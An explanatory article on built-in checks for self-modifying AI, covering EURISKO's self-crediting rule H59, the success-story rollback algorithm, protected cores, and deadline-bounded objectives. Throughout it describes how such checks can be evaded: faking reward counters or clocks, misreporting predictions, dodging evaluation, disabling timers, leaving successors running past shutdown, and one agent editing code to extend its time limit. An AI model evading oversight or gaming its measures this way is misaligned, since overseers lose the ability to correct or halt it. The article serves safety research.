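# Time-outs, progress tests and tripwires for self-modifying AI: can an agent carry a built-in check on its own change?

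## Self-modification, and what a check on it has to do

In artificial intelligence, self-modification is a change that a system makes to its own code, weights (the numbers a trained model computes with), objective or decision procedure. The system may edit itself directly or build a successor, a new version that carries on its work. People pursue self-modification because a system that improves itself may then be better at making the next improvement. This also worries people, because repeated changes might outpace or escape the control of those responsible for the system, an outcome called "runaway self-change".

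One response is to build in a check (any mechanism that limits, undoes or halts the system's changes to itself). But a check is code and stored numbers, like the rest of the program, so a program that can rewrite those may be able to rewrite the check. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, encountered this problem in the early 1980s with a program named EURISKO.

### EURISKO and rule H59

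EURISKO looked for discoveries by applying heuristics, or rules of thumb, to the concepts of a field such as number theory, circuit design or a war game. Its predecessor, AM, had stopped making discoveries in mathematics after about 200. According to Johnson's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984), Lenat blamed AM's rules, which he had written for sets and which worked poorly for the arithmetic AM had reached. So he wanted EURISKO to find new rules too. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes storing every rule in the same format as every other concept, a record with named slots, so that a rule for improving concepts could also work on other rules.

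Records had a score called Worth, from 0 to 1000. The Worth of the energy gun, a weapon in the war game, fell from 500 to 100 as simulated battles showed that it was possible to buy a ship enough armor to make the gun ineffective. Such scores also reflected how useful an item had been to the program itself, for instance how little processor time it had wasted and how many fruitful variations it had produced. Other things being equal, EURISKO chose to run rules with higher Worth, so those rules had more influence on what it did next.

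One of the first rules that EURISKO produced, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat examined it and could not tell what made it so good. When he monitored it as it ran, he saw that whenever the program made a new conjecture of high Worth, H59 added its own name to the discoverers. In Johnson's account, the rule searched for concepts that already had high Worth and wrote its name in the slot for their creator. In both accounts, H59 credited itself with discoveries to which it had contributed nothing. This is measure tampering, which means raising a score by altering the measure, its inputs or its record, without the improvement that the score should show. Here, H59 altered the record of who had discovered what.

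H59 needed no motive, because EURISKO generated variants and favored those that scored well, whether or not the score reflected useful work. The same kind of search won Lenat a national tournament of the war game Traveller. In the game, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 crew and put 101 aboard. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat cheerfully called such finds loopholes, since he wanted to win under the rules as written, but H59 exploited a loophole in EURISKO's own scoring rules, which he cared about more.

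Lenat found such manipulation hard to prevent. The rules had full access to EURISKO's code, so they would also have had access to any safeguard he put there. He settled for a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify, an early example of a protected core. He described this remedy in one sentence and did not say how well it worked. It may also matter that H59 was exposed by the size of its score. A rule whose score had leveled off at 700 might have kept its false credits for longer. Lenat did, however, review the program's output after every 12 hours or so of running, removing rules he thought invalid and rewarding those he understood and liked.

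A stranger rule turned up during what Lenat admitted was an ill-advised experiment. Under this rule, all machine-made heuristics were terrible and EURISKO should eliminate them. The rule was itself machine-made, and EURISKO picked it as one of the first to eliminate, which ended the problem. Lenat attributed this to luck, which seems right, because with a different order of deletion the program could have lost most of what it had learned. The rule acted directly on which rules were kept, rather than falsifying credits as H59 did, so even an accurate scoring system might not have helped once the deletions began.

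### The parts of the agent and the cycle of change

Separating five parts of a self-modifying agent helps explain what went wrong in cases like these. The policy picks the next action. In EURISKO, it consisted of the rules and the loop that selected a task and ran rules on it. The objective is what the agent's choices aim at. If someone writes it down as a function that scores outcomes, that function is the agent's utility function. EURISKO had nothing so explicit, and the aim of finding useful concepts and rules was largely Lenat's. The measure is the score or signal by which a change counts as an improvement, which in EURISKO was Worth. The objective and the measure are easy to confuse, but H59 scored well on the measure without serving the objective. The clock counts time or steps, and EURISKO gave each task a budget of time and memory. The acceptance rule determines whether a change stays.

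Lenat made much of this editable. Even the control loop was a set of ordinary records, because he hoped EURISKO would improve it, but the attempts always caused bugs.

Change in such a system goes round in a cycle: propose a change, judge it, adopt or discard it, and begin again with whichever version is left. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a survey of software-writing agents that learn from their own work, put the cycle into symbols. Let $A_t$ be the agent's configuration at round $t$. An update mechanism $U$ takes that configuration, a record $\tau_t$ of what the agent did and the feedback $f_t$ it got, and returns a candidate:

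$$\widetilde{A}_{t+1} = U(A_t, \tau_t, f_t)$$

If the candidate passes, $A_{t+1} = \widetilde{A}_{t+1}$. If it fails, $A_{t+1} = A_t$ and the agent carries on as it was.

EURISKO once made a bad change to its own rules, undid it, and added safeguards against repeating it. A rule named H12 had a good record, so another rule proposed generalizing it. The variant had OR where H12 had AND in its quick test of relevance. It therefore passed that test on many more tasks but was truly relevant to no more than H12 had been, and EURISKO deleted it. The program then wrote several new rules, each of which would have blocked the mistake. It gave each only some chance of taking effect and recorded how they performed. The two that survived were a ban on replacing AND with OR in a rule's conditions and a variant of one of the other new rules.

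That last step makes the cycle recursive. EURISKO kept a rule about how to change rules, and that rule altered its later changes. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) uses the same criterion, calling a loop recursive if a change that the system retains affects how it produces the next improvement. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two systems that write programs, score them and keep the best, don't meet this criterion because their rules for proposing and selecting programs stay largely fixed. In the notation above, recursion means that $U$ needs a subscript $t$ as well. The discussion site LessWrong counts EURISKO among the first recursively self-improving systems, and EURISKO does meet the criterion. The criterion doesn't require the changes to be fast or to make the system better.

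In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) add a distinction that is important for checks. A structural change alters the part of the system that proposes improvements, while a criterion change alters the evaluator or the definition of success. A system could make either change without the other, but only a criterion change alters the standard for judging improvements.

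### Four kinds of check, and what they depend on

A time-out ends a run, or the permission to self-modify, after a set time or number of steps. EURISKO's budgets were a small-scale version of this. Rules ran on a task until the budget was gone or all the rules had finished.

A progress criterion keeps a change only if the measure improves afterwards. Something like this criterion eliminated H12's variant, and the success-story algorithm of the 1990s turned the idea into a precise procedure.

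With an acceptance test, the judgment comes earlier, because a proposed change must pass a proof or a statistical test before it takes effect. EURISKO did a modest amount of this when it tried candidate rules for designing fleets against the records of past battles.

A tripwire halts the system when a monitored quantity crosses a set value. EURISKO had at least the monitoring part of a tripwire, since it kept average running times for its functions and could use them to detect that it was probably stuck in an endless loop.

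Each of these checks works only if the thing it reads and the code that enforces it both survive the change being checked. A time-out reads a clock and relies on some code to stop the run. A change that resets the count, raises the limit or deletes the stopping code disables the time-out. In EURISKO, the budget for a task could change while the rules were running.

The progress criterion has a subtler version of the problem. Suppose an agent scores 60, then adopts a change that happens to rewrite some of the scoring code, and now scores 90. The criterion keeps the change. But the 90 comes from the new scoring code, and the old code might have given the new version a 50. Write $M_t$ for the measure as it stands at round $t$. The comparison that anyone would want is

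$$M_t(A_{t+1}) > M_t(A_t),$$

and the comparison that the agent actually makes is

$$M_{t+1}(A_{t+1}) > M_t(A_t).$$

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) likewise warns that when a system revises its own evaluation criteria, a higher score may reflect a change in what the system measures. Leaving the formula alone is not enough, as H59 illustrates, because the records it uses can also be altered.

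An acceptance test avoids this mistake, since the old version runs the test with the old measure. But if the change that passed also altered the testing code, the new version will give the next candidate a different test. Pu and colleagues note that revising an improvement mechanism can invalidate verification that researchers did earlier. A tripwire can fail even if its code is intact, when a change moves the dangerous activity somewhere that the monitored quantity does not cover.

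A change can break the check without targeting it or benefiting from breaking it. While experimenting with Lisp, the language it ran on, EURISKO arrived at the concept of atoms, Lisp's elementary symbols. It could then destroy its own running environment by overwriting part of them, which Lenat also found hard to prevent. This looks like plain breakage, and a check that lives in the same memory as the rest of the program is exposed to it as well as to the kind of selection that produced H59.

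The obvious answer is to keep the measure fixed. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes this, with a single outer evaluator that stays the same for a whole chain of versions and judges each version against the one that produced it. That suits an experimenter, who can keep the evaluator where the system can't access it. If an agent carries its evaluator inside it, something else has to keep the evaluator from changing. Freezing the evaluator also has a drawback. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) argues that a self-improvement loop can get no better than the evaluator it improves against, and reports that researchers have responded by putting evaluators through the same kind of loop. Some research agents now revise their own grading rubrics, and in one framework, Red Queen, the criterion evolves alongside the systems it judges. People therefore have good reasons to change the evaluator,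 even though it is the part that a check most needs to keep fixed.

### Code, weights, prompts and successors

How exposed a check is depends partly on what the system changes. Zhou and colleagues order the targets by depth. The shallowest are assets (memory, skills, tools and the context the model reads), followed by architecture, which includes the harness (the program that surrounds a language model and runs its tools), and then the model's own parameters. Deeper changes can affect more decisions, and their effects are harder to trace to a cause or reverse.

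Changes to prompts and tools are the mildest in this ordering. They mostly leave text that a person can read and restore, though a stored instruction to skip a test could do real damage. Code edits also leave a readable difference, but the harness is a natural place for time limits and test procedures, so an agent that edits its harness may be able to change its own checks. Retraining is harder to review because it changes a very large number of weights at once, and nobody can check the result line by line. It could also change the agent's goals without anyone having written a new objective.

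Building a successor is hard to check because it can leave the original agent unchanged. The agent's time-out and protected core still work, but they don't constrain the successor unless whoever or whatever built it carried them over. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the original idea was about building successors. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good proposed that sufficiently capable machines could help design more capable ones. This process does not require one program that rewrites itself. It can involve AI agents, human researchers, automated evaluators and hardware, so a check that monitors a single program for edits would not detect it.

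As of late 2026, AI systems do all four of these things, to very different degrees. Zhou and colleagues found that coding products mostly make the shallower changes, to assets that people can inspect and harnesses that people can edit, while some research systems also use coding feedback to retain changes in the model's weights. Researchers are also studying changes to the improver itself, but there is little evidence that these help. Of 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving, Chen and colleagues counted 26 in which researchers claim a better improvement procedure. Of those 26, 23 included some comparison, usually a favorable one, but only 4 compared an earlier procedure with a later one from identical starting points on the same budget, so the claim remains mostly untested.

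AI systems are helping to build their successors inside AI companies, with people still involved. Anthropic reported that its Claude models had written more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, and that the time people spent reviewing this code had become a new bottleneck.

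## Keeping the check in code the agent cannot change

If an AI system changes itself faster than people can review the changes, a small program could review some of them, provided that the system can't rewrite that program. Lenat tried this on a small scale when he prevented EURISKO's rules from changing some of its code. A more ambitious proposal is to let an agent rewrite anything except a protected core, which measures the agent's progress and undoes the changes that fail.

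The main advantage of such a core is that it can check a change without predicting its effects. Predicting what a new learning method will do is hard, and probably gets harder as the agent becomes more capable. But adding up the agent's reward and comparing rates before and after a change takes a few lines of arithmetic, however sophisticated the change. The core can therefore stay the same while the rest of the agent improves, and people can check it line by line before they switch the agent on. The same code also scores the old and new versions, so a change can't get approved by altering how it is scored.

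### The success-story algorithm

*Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) develops this idea most fully. Its success-story algorithm applies to an agent with a single life, whose clock never resets, even when a new task begins. The environment occasionally gives the agent a numerical reward, and $R(t)$ is the total reward by step $t$. Some of the agent's actions change its policy. The algorithm treats these like any other action, so time spent learning counts the same as time spent on the task.

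The algorithm keeps a stack, a list from which the last item added is the first removed. At the end of each evaluation, it adds a tag recording the current step and the total reward so far. Before the agent changes part of its policy, the algorithm adds a copy of the old part. These entries are enough to undo the agent's changes one batch at a time, starting with the latest.

At the next evaluation, at step $t$, the algorithm takes the newest tag, from step $t'$, and the tag below it, from step $t''$ (or step 0 if there is no other). It then checks whether

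$$\frac{R(t)-R(t')}{t-t'} > \frac{R(t)-R(t'')}{t-t''}$$

In words, the agent must have earned reward faster since the newest tag than since the one below it. If it has, the changes stay, a new tag goes on the stack and the agent carries on. If it hasn't, the algorithm uses the saved copies to put the policy back as it was before $t'$, removes that tag and repeats the comparison with the next two tags down. It stops when a comparison succeeds or no old tags remain. Let $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_V$ be the steps of the tags that survive. They satisfy

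$$\frac{R(t)}{t} < \frac{R(t)-R(t_1)}{t-t_1} < \frac{R(t)-R(t_2)}{t-t_2} < \dots < \frac{R(t)-R(t_V)}{t-t_V}$$

Comparing the newest two tags is enough to guarantee the whole chain, because earlier evaluations have already put the older ones in order.

As an example, take an agent that changes its policy at steps 40 and 80, right after evaluations, when its total reward is 5 and then 12. By step 100 the total is 20. The average rate since step 0 is 20/100, or 0.20. Since step 40 it is 15/60, or 0.25, and since step 80 it is 8/20, or 0.40. The rates rise, so both changes stay. Then the agent slows down, and by step 200 the total is only 30. The three rates are now 30/200 = 0.150, 25/160 = 0.156 and 18/120 = 0.150. The last is lower than the one before it, so the algorithm undoes the second change. The first survives narrowly, because 0.156 is still more than 0.150. (The evaluation at step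 100 also left a tag, but no change followed it, so removing that tag restores nothing.)

All these rates cover the time up to the present, so a change that brought little reward at first but made later changes better shares the credit for what followed. This matters if the aim is to improve how the agent learns. No change becomes permanent, because later evaluations repeat the comparison for the changes that survived.

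The algorithm assigns credit crudely, though. It keeps or undoes all the changes made between two evaluations together, and it judges each batch only by the reward rate since then. A useless change could survive because of a lucky streak or because the task became easier. Schmidhuber and colleagues also acknowledged that the algorithm makes little sense where reward keeps falling whatever the agent does, since useful changes then look as bad as harmful ones.

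### What happened when researchers ran it

In one of their experiments, the agent had to learn to compute functions. Its policy was a table giving the probability of each of seven instructions in each of 50 program cells. Four of the instructions did arithmetic or moved numbers, and one jumped back to the start. Another raised a chosen probability in the table by 15%, and the last ended a round of self-modification. The agent thus changed its table by running programs drawn from that same table. All the probabilities started equal, so at first the agent behaved randomly.

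In each trial the agent received random numbers $x$, $y$ and $z$, and it earned a reward of 1 if its answer was within 0.0001 of the right one. The first function was $x+y$. As the agent improved, the researchers gradually moved it to $x+y-z$, then $(x+y-z)^2$, $(x+y-z)^4$ and finally $(x+y-z)^8$. An evaluation followed every fifth reward after a round of self-modification.

After about 100 million trials, the agent computed the last function almost perfectly. The researchers estimated that random search would have needed about $10^{17}$ trials on average to find a solution. The agent had made about 500,000 self-modifications, of which only about 200 were still in force at the end.

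So the algorithm can discard nearly all of an agent's changes to itself and still leave a working agent. But the researchers reported no run without rollback for this experiment, and they attributed much of the speed to the gradual increase in difficulty, so it's hard to tell how much the rollback contributed.

Another of their experiments did compare learning with and without rollback. A search program looked for routes to goals in a 23-by-23 maze, and after each success a learning rule made the instructions it had used more likely. The program worked through four sets of goals, keeping what it had learned from one set to the next. It needed 1.82 million steps in total without rollback and 873,000 with it, even though the researchers had tuned the learning rate for each version. At the end, 996 changes were in force without rollback and 63 with it. The version without rollback worked only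 at low learning rates, while the version with rollback found every goal at every rate they tried, from 0.01 to 0.95.

The maze program had trouble partly because it became too committed to its solution for the fifth goal. Rollback undid some of that learning when the rewards stopped, which made the sixth goal easier to find. This is good evidence that rollback can protect a learner from overreacting to its own successes. It is weak evidence about tampering, because the function-learning agent had no instruction for writing to the reward total, the clock or the stack, and the maze program's learning rule changed only its instruction probabilities.

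The function-learning agent could, however, influence when evaluations happened. Schmidhuber and colleagues allowed this deliberately, because nobody knows in advance how long a change will take to improve results. They noted that the agent could use this influence to protect itself temporarily from evaluation and rollback. A change that stopped the agent from receiving any reward would also have postponed the evaluation that could undo it. The researchers kept every instruction's probability at or above a small minimum, so the agent would still have tried each one occasionally and might have found a reward by chance. The clock also kept running, so a long period without reward would have counted against the change at the next evaluation.

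### What the agent must not be able to reach

Suppose the change at step 80 in the example also alters the counter, so that it adds 5 at every later step, whatever the agent earns. At step 200 the total is 12 + 600 = 612 instead of 30. The rates are 612/200 = 3.06, 607/160 = 3.79 and 600/120 = 5. Because they rise, the algorithm keeps the change it would otherwise have undone.

The damage extends to later changes. If the agent makes a real improvement at step 200, the counter still adds 5 a step, so the rate is 5 whether measured from step 80 or step 200. The algorithm requires an increase, so it undoes the improvement. From then on, a change can survive only if it pushes the apparent rate even higher. As with H59, all of this can happen without the agent having a motive.

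The clock needs protection as well as the counter, because a change that slows the clock can also pass the check. If the counter is accurate but the clock runs at a third of its proper speed after step 80, it will read 120 at step 200. The rates are then 0.25, 0.31 and 0.45, and the change stays. The saved versions need protection too. If the change overwrites the saved copy of the old policy with the new policy, the comparison will correctly reject the change, but the rollback will reinstall it. An agent that can edit the restore routine could get the same result by making the routine do nothing. The code that starts an evaluation belongs inside the core for the same reason.

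The source of the reward is the hardest part to protect because much of it may lie outside the computer. It could be a camera, a set of software tests or a person pressing a button. If the agent covers the camera or misleads the person, an untouched counter will accurately add up rewards the agent didn't earn. "Wireheading" often means getting the reward signal without doing what it was meant to reward. In 2013, Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, surveyed proposals for preventing it and concluded that the problem remained unsolved for self-improving systems above a certain level of capability.

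### Privilege levels and the information that reaches the core

The function-learning agent had too few instructions to reach most of these parts. An agent that writes and runs ordinary software needs some other barrier, and processors already provide one by running code at different privilege levels, often called rings. The core of the operating system runs in ring 0 and can write to any memory. Ordinary applications run in ring 3, and the processor blocks them from writing to the operating system's memory directly.

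In a 2012 online forum discussion, one participant suggested using these rings to make some of an AI's code harder for the AI to change. Ring 0 would hold a small, reliable routine that stopped the AI from making itself unstable or giving itself more access than it should have. Others considered putting the AI's utility function there.

The most interesting reply applies even if the hardware protection works. Suppose the utility function $U$ is in ring 0, and the code that predicts the consequences of actions is in ring 3. A change to ring 3 alone could make the agent pursue a different function, $Q$. The new prediction code accurately works out which action is best according to $Q$. It then reports that this action leads to an outcome that $U$ rates highly and that every other action leads to one that $U$ rates poorly. $U$ is unchanged, but it rates only the reported outcomes, so the agent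 takes the action that is best according to $Q$.

Another participant considered checking the prediction code against test cases, but conceded that a bad change could preserve the correct results on those cases and misreport everything else. A later commenter pointed out that even code in read-only memory is useless if the rest of the system acts without running it. The original proposer finally claimed only that protected code would be a good start but might not be enough, which seems about right if one accepts the reply.

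The reply is convincing where the core relies on predictions from code that the agent can edit. It applies less directly to the success-story algorithm, whose core uses no predictions and only adds up reward after it arrives. Measuring results has an advantage over predicting them, because the agent would have to interfere with the reward itself to get around the check. That may be harder than changing a prediction, but how much harder depends on where the reward comes from.

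### Later designs with a fixed part

Later designers also kept part of the system fixed, such as the outer loop of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites itself. But they have disagreed about which part to keep fixed. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel wanted it to be whatever would make an agent keep its original goals as it became far more intelligent. In *GOLEM*, Goertzel (2014) argued informally that the Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture (GOLEM), which would be wrapped around another AI system, might achieve this.

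The blog post *Chinese Parent Theorem* (Goertzel, 2010) had already sketched a closely related design. A Searcher looks for new programs for the agent to run, and a Predictor estimates how likely each program is to lead to various possible futures. A Goal Evaluator outside the agent rates how well those futures fulfill the goal, and the agent runs the program with the highest expected rating. The agent can replace its Searcher and Predictor with better ones, but the Goal Evaluator, the Tester and the program that runs the whole process are fixed. The Tester checks how well each candidate Predictor would have done on records of the past. The goal also includes preserving this arrangement.

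Goertzel conjectured that one could prove such an agent would keep its architecture while pursuing its goal. He had started a proof but hadn't finished it. The conjecture assumes that the Goal Evaluator works correctly and that nobody interferes with the hardware. These are large assumptions, because a correct measure and a core that stays intact are most of what a designer would want the proof to establish.

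When a reader commented that the first thing to prove was that the system wouldn't wirehead itself, Goertzel replied that it could do that only by modifying the fixed parts. This doesn't seem to follow, because the Goal Evaluator rates futures predicted by a replaceable Predictor. The Tester rules out Predictors that do badly on past data, but a Predictor could do well on that data and still be wrong about situations that have never come up. An agent that always picks the program with the highest predicted rating will also tend to pick programs that the Predictor overrates. It could therefore drift away from its goal even if no fixed part is modified.

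Goertzel thought the Goal Evaluator was the hard part. It would have to update the goal as the world changed while preserving the spirit of the original, which he considered very subjective. Building the evaluator on the same plan wouldn't help, because it would then need its own evaluator. He accepted that the chain of evaluators has to end somewhere, perhaps with a person or with hard-wired code.

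Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013), in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, concentrated on the system's motivations. Their architecture, AERA, starts from a small seed of code written by its designers. It builds models of itself and its surroundings, adding components as it learns and dropping those that perform poorly. The paper describes three kinds of bound on this process. First, the system's mission includes constraints as well as goals. Second, the architecture prevents the system from rewriting some parts of itself, such as the management of its motivations, because a system that rewrote this might escape its designers' constraints. Third, any real system has limited time, memory and knowledge.

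A prototype learned by observation to hold real-time dialogue with people, which suggests that fixed motivations can leave a system plenty of room to learn. But this is a weak test of whether the bound would hold, since learning to converse probably gave the prototype few ways around its motivations. A more serious concern is that if the designers got the motivations wrong, the protection would preserve their mistake, and they might have no easy way to correct it. The researchers wanted these systems to run for long periods without their designers. Operators could only give the system instructions, which it would evaluate in light of what it knew.

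Designers could make a self-modifying system easier to predict by letting it change less of itself, but this would also limit how far it can improve. According to *Approaches and Assumptions of Self-Programming* (2009), a system that can reprogram itself at more levels is more flexible but less stable and harder to analyze. The success-story algorithm lets the agent change even how it learns, so the algorithm depends heavily on being able to undo changes that go wrong.

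### What a rollback cannot restore

Apart from its tags, the stack in the success-story algorithm holds only old parts of the policy, so a rollback does not undo changes the agent has made to its working memory or environment. In the example, the second change was in force for 120 steps before the algorithm undid it. In a maze, that only wasted time. An agent with internet access could have sent messages, spent money or deleted files by then, and restoring its old code would reverse none of this. It could also have started a copy of itself on another machine, which would keep running after the rollback restored the original.

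Many current agents keep notes for later use, which causes a subtler problem. The restored version may read notes written by the version it replaced. If these include a recommendation to make the change that the core has just undone, the agent may make it again. The core could also return the notes to their earlier state, but then the agent would lose whatever it had correctly learned since.

More frequent evaluations would give a bad change less time to do harm, but each decision would rest on less evidence. At step 100, the second change in the example looked like the agent's best so far, with a rate of 0.40, and the rate took another 100 steps to fall far enough. Some harmful actions take only one step, so even an evaluation after every step would come too late to prevent them.

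*Pondering Invariant Properties of Self-Modifying Systems* (Bukatin, 2024) raises the same concern about testing in general. If a process is smarter than anything before it and has bad properties, it may be too late to respond once it is running. Bukatin proposes introducing changes gradually. New components would at first run on a slow clock and in only a few copies of the system, then speed up as confidence in them grew. Some older copies would run unchanged indefinitely.

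Slowing a component should help with damage that builds up over time, because the rest of the system has longer to react. It would help less against a single harmful message, which a slow component can still send. The older copies could take over after a failure, but only if the new version could not alter them or shut them down, so they would need the same protection as the core.

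## Making the time limit part of the agent's goal

As an agent becomes more capable, it may find more ways around a protected core. Designers could keep adding protection, or they could try to give the agent an objective that getting around the limit wouldn't advance. For a time-out, that means writing the deadline into the objective, so that nothing after the deadline adds to the agent's score.

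### Three kinds of time-out

"Time-out" can mean three different things. A cut-off ends the run from outside, for instance when an operator's timer kills the process. An expiring permission lets the agent keep running but takes away its ability to modify itself. A bounded objective counts only what happens before a set date. If the agent earns reward $r_t$ at step $t$ and the deadline is step $T$, its score is

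$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

however long the agent actually runs.

A cut-off doesn't change the agent's objective. If the agent earns reward at every step, stopping reduces its total reward, so a plan that disables the timer can score better than one that doesn't. An expiring permission to self-modify gives the agent a similar reason to extend the permission, and it also requires someone to define self-modification. Before the permission expired, the agent could install a component that takes its instructions from an ordinary data file. It could then keep changing its behavior by editing the file, without changing its code.

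A bounded objective removes the agent's reason to evade the limit, but it doesn't make the agent stop. Every action after the deadline scores the same, so the objective gives the agent no reason to either continue or shut down. Designers would therefore also want a cut-off. The two are compatible because the agent loses nothing when the timer ends its run at the deadline.

### Targets and constraints

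The 2011 LessWrong thread *Why not just write failsafe rules into the superintelligent machine?* began with a request for arguments against making an AI safe by adding rules, such as Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. One contributor replied by imagining a paperclip maximizer, an AI whose only objective is to make as many paperclips as possible, with a rule against making more than 10,000 a day. The AI could delete the rule or build other maximizers that lacked it. It could also make giant paperclips that later broke into millions of small ones, or spin the Earth so fast that a day lasted a fraction of a second. The contributor doubted that anyone could block every workaround, and concluded that the AI has to be one that doesn't want to break the rule.

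A skeptic asked where this difference between a rule and a want came from. If an AI is programmed to optimize something for ten seconds, why would it care about the optimizing but not the ten seconds? Why should a time limit on self-improvement be harder to value than a rising reward number?

The first answers compared the AI to people. A businessman who only wants money will pay the taxes he has to and look for a tax shelter, while one who likes paying taxes won't look for one. The skeptic fairly objected that a similar comparison, with people who try to overcome their own compulsions, was anthropomorphic. A later answer instead described an optimizer, which searches for the plan that best reaches its target and discards plans that miss it. A constraint restricts this search but isn't part of the target. The optimizer therefore doesn't rate a plan lower for getting around the constraint,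 and will choose such a plan if it gets closer to the target.

Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step and a timer will stop it after 100 steps. It could spend 5 steps disabling the timer, earning nothing during them, and then run until step 1,000. If its objective counts all reward, it scores 995 by disabling the timer and 100 by leaving it alone. If its objective counts only reward from the first 100 steps, it scores 95 by disabling the timer and still scores 100 by leaving it alone. With the second objective, the agent does better by leaving the timer alone, even if it places no value on the timer itself.

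The two sides turned out to agree. The skeptic had meant that limits on time, space and energy should be part of what the AI is specified to optimize, as in computing as many digits of pi as possible within a set time. The other participant had thought the skeptic was defending separate failsafe rules, and agreed that anything important should go into the target. That participant had argued only that this was safer than relying on a constraint, and had made no claim about how easy it would be.

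The wording of the target still matters. A goal of running for ten seconds doesn't rule out running for twenty, as the same participant pointed out, because an agent that runs for twenty seconds has also run for ten. Another contributor compared two ways of limiting a paperclip maker to ten a day. The agent has a reason to get around the limit if it gets a point for every paperclip that exists and is only permitted to make ten, but not if it gets a point for each paperclip it makes, up to ten a day. Without a final date, though, even the second version has an unlimited number of days of production to protect, and the contributor thought it would probably wipe out all life to protect them.

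All of this applies to agents that compare plans by a score. EURISKO had no explicit objective that Lenat could have added a deadline to, and the same may be true of a system whose goals emerge from training.

### How a deadline changes the value of self-improvement

A bounded objective also affects whether self-improvement is worth the time. Suppose an agent can earn 1 a step for all $T$ steps, for a total of $T$. Or it can spend the first $c$ steps improving itself, earning nothing, and then earn $1+g$ a step for the rest. Improvement pays if

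$$(1+g)(T-c) > T, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad g > \frac{c}{T-c}$$

With $c = 10$ and $T = 100$, the agent needs a gain of more than 10/90, or about 0.11. With $T = 12$, it has only two steps left to benefit from the change, so it needs a gain of more than 5, which means working more than six times as fast. If $T$ is 10 or less, no gain is large enough. As $T$ grows, the required gain shrinks toward zero, so an agent with no deadline has a reason to make almost any improvement it can.

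The deadline also affects how much the agent should improve itself to maximize its total. If each step of self-improvement adds 0.02 to the later rate, then $g = 0.02c$ and the total is $(1+0.02c)(T-c)$, which is highest at $c = T/2 - 25$. With a deadline of 50 steps or fewer, the agent does best with no self-improvement. With a deadline of 100 steps, it does best to spend 25 on self-improvement. With 1,000 steps, it does best to spend 475, after which it works more than ten times as fast as it did at the start. A short deadline discourages self-improvement without forbidding it, and designers don't have to decide which changes count as self-improvement.

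*The advantage of not being open-ended*, an article from a series on designing safer AI, makes the same argument using the example of a woodcutter sharpening an axe. Someone with ten trees to fell should stop sharpening once another minute would save only six seconds per tree. The article proposes handling a program that improves programs in the same way. The operator asks it to improve a chess program and allows 10 million processor cycles in total for improving both itself and the chess program. The program first spends up to 10,000 cycles on a proposal for dividing the budget, then waits for approval. The hope is that people, or a weaker program, could understand this one simple decision even if they couldn't follow the work itself.

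The calculation assumes that time spent on self-improvement is taken from the task. If the agent can improve itself on a second computer while it works on the first, $c$ falls to nearly zero and even a short deadline gives little protection. A short deadline also gives little protection if the agent improves itself very quickly. With $c = 1$ and $T = 12$, a gain of about 0.09 is enough to make self-improvement worthwhile. The calculation also assumes that the reward reflects real work. If measure tampering took two steps and multiplied the recorded reward by a hundred, it would be well worth doing before a deadline of 12.

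A commenter on the article objected that a limited budget doesn't help if the goal is open-ended. If there is no upper bound on how good a chess program can be, the AI still has a reason to get more resources, perhaps by running a successor on another computer or persuading its operator to increase the budget. Like other constraints, the budget limits what the AI may use without changing what it is trying to achieve. The commenter wanted goals that need only limited resources to fulfill. The article recommends something close to this: tasks like chess puzzles, where a good enough solution exists and the program can tell when it has found one. But the objection does apply to the article's worked example, which asks for the greatest expected improvement within the budget.

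### Clocks, successors and lasting effects

A time limit needs some way to determine when the deadline arrives. If the objective counts reward until a clock reads $T$, the agent has a reason to slow the clock, because that gives it more time to collect reward. In the LessWrong thread's spinning Earth example, the agent leaves the clock alone and changes the length of the day instead. A program could also get around a budget set in processor cycles by having another computer do part of the work and treating the results as data. At least one AI research agent has since responded to a time limit by editing code to extend it.

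An objective could instead refer to the actual time, with the clock only as evidence of it. The agent would then gain nothing by falsifying the clock, but it could never be quite certain of the time. Suppose the clock shows that the deadline has passed, and the agent assigns a 0.1% probability to the clock being fast. In the other 99.9% of cases, nothing it does affects its score, so it acts on the unlikely case and carries on as if the deadline hadn't arrived. A small penalty for acting after the deadline would fix this if it outweighed the agent's expected gain from the chance that the clock is fast, but the agent's objective would then no longer end at the deadline.

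A time limit is harder to extend to an agent's successors. In the LessWrong thread, one contributor argued that a failsafe in the first version of a self-improving AI probably wouldn't survive many rounds of rebuilding, because each version would have the failsafe but no goal of preserving it. A deadline in the objective seems better placed, since an agent does pursue its objective, though whether it would preserve that objective through its own changes is a separate question. But an agent whose objective covers only the first 100 steps gets the same score from a helper that stops at step 100 as from one that never stops. If building the limit into the helper takes any effort, the agent does better by leaving it out.

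Tyler's *Stopping Superintelligence*, an essay about machines that switch themselves off at a set time, raises a similar worry. People might turn off the original machine and find that its many subordinates and hired helpers are still working on its task. Tyler proposed a quiescent state before the shutdown, in which the machine's utility depends on not doing any of the things that used to produce utility. This gives the machine a reason to tell its helpers to stop. He would also have the machine count anything it builds as part of itself.

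The quiescent state might help, but the machine could prepare for it. If the earlier objective gives no weight to what happens in the quiescent state, the machine could set up helpers beforehand and erase its own record of them, so that it would not know of any to call off. The designers can avoid this by giving the quiescent state weight from the start, provided that they can define what counts as a helper. It is unclear whether the definition should include software that the machine wrote for a customer, or a person it persuaded to carry on its work.

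Tyler also saw a dilemma in whether the agent should care about what happens after its shutdown. If it does, it has a reason to leave things behind that will keep managing the world for it, so it would in effect continue to operate. If it doesn't, it can put problems off until after the deadline. An agent that values nothing after the year 2100 won't protect the world of 2101 from its waste. He compared this to a theory of aging on which natural selection tends to delay the effects of harmful genes until late in life, when they reduce reproduction less.

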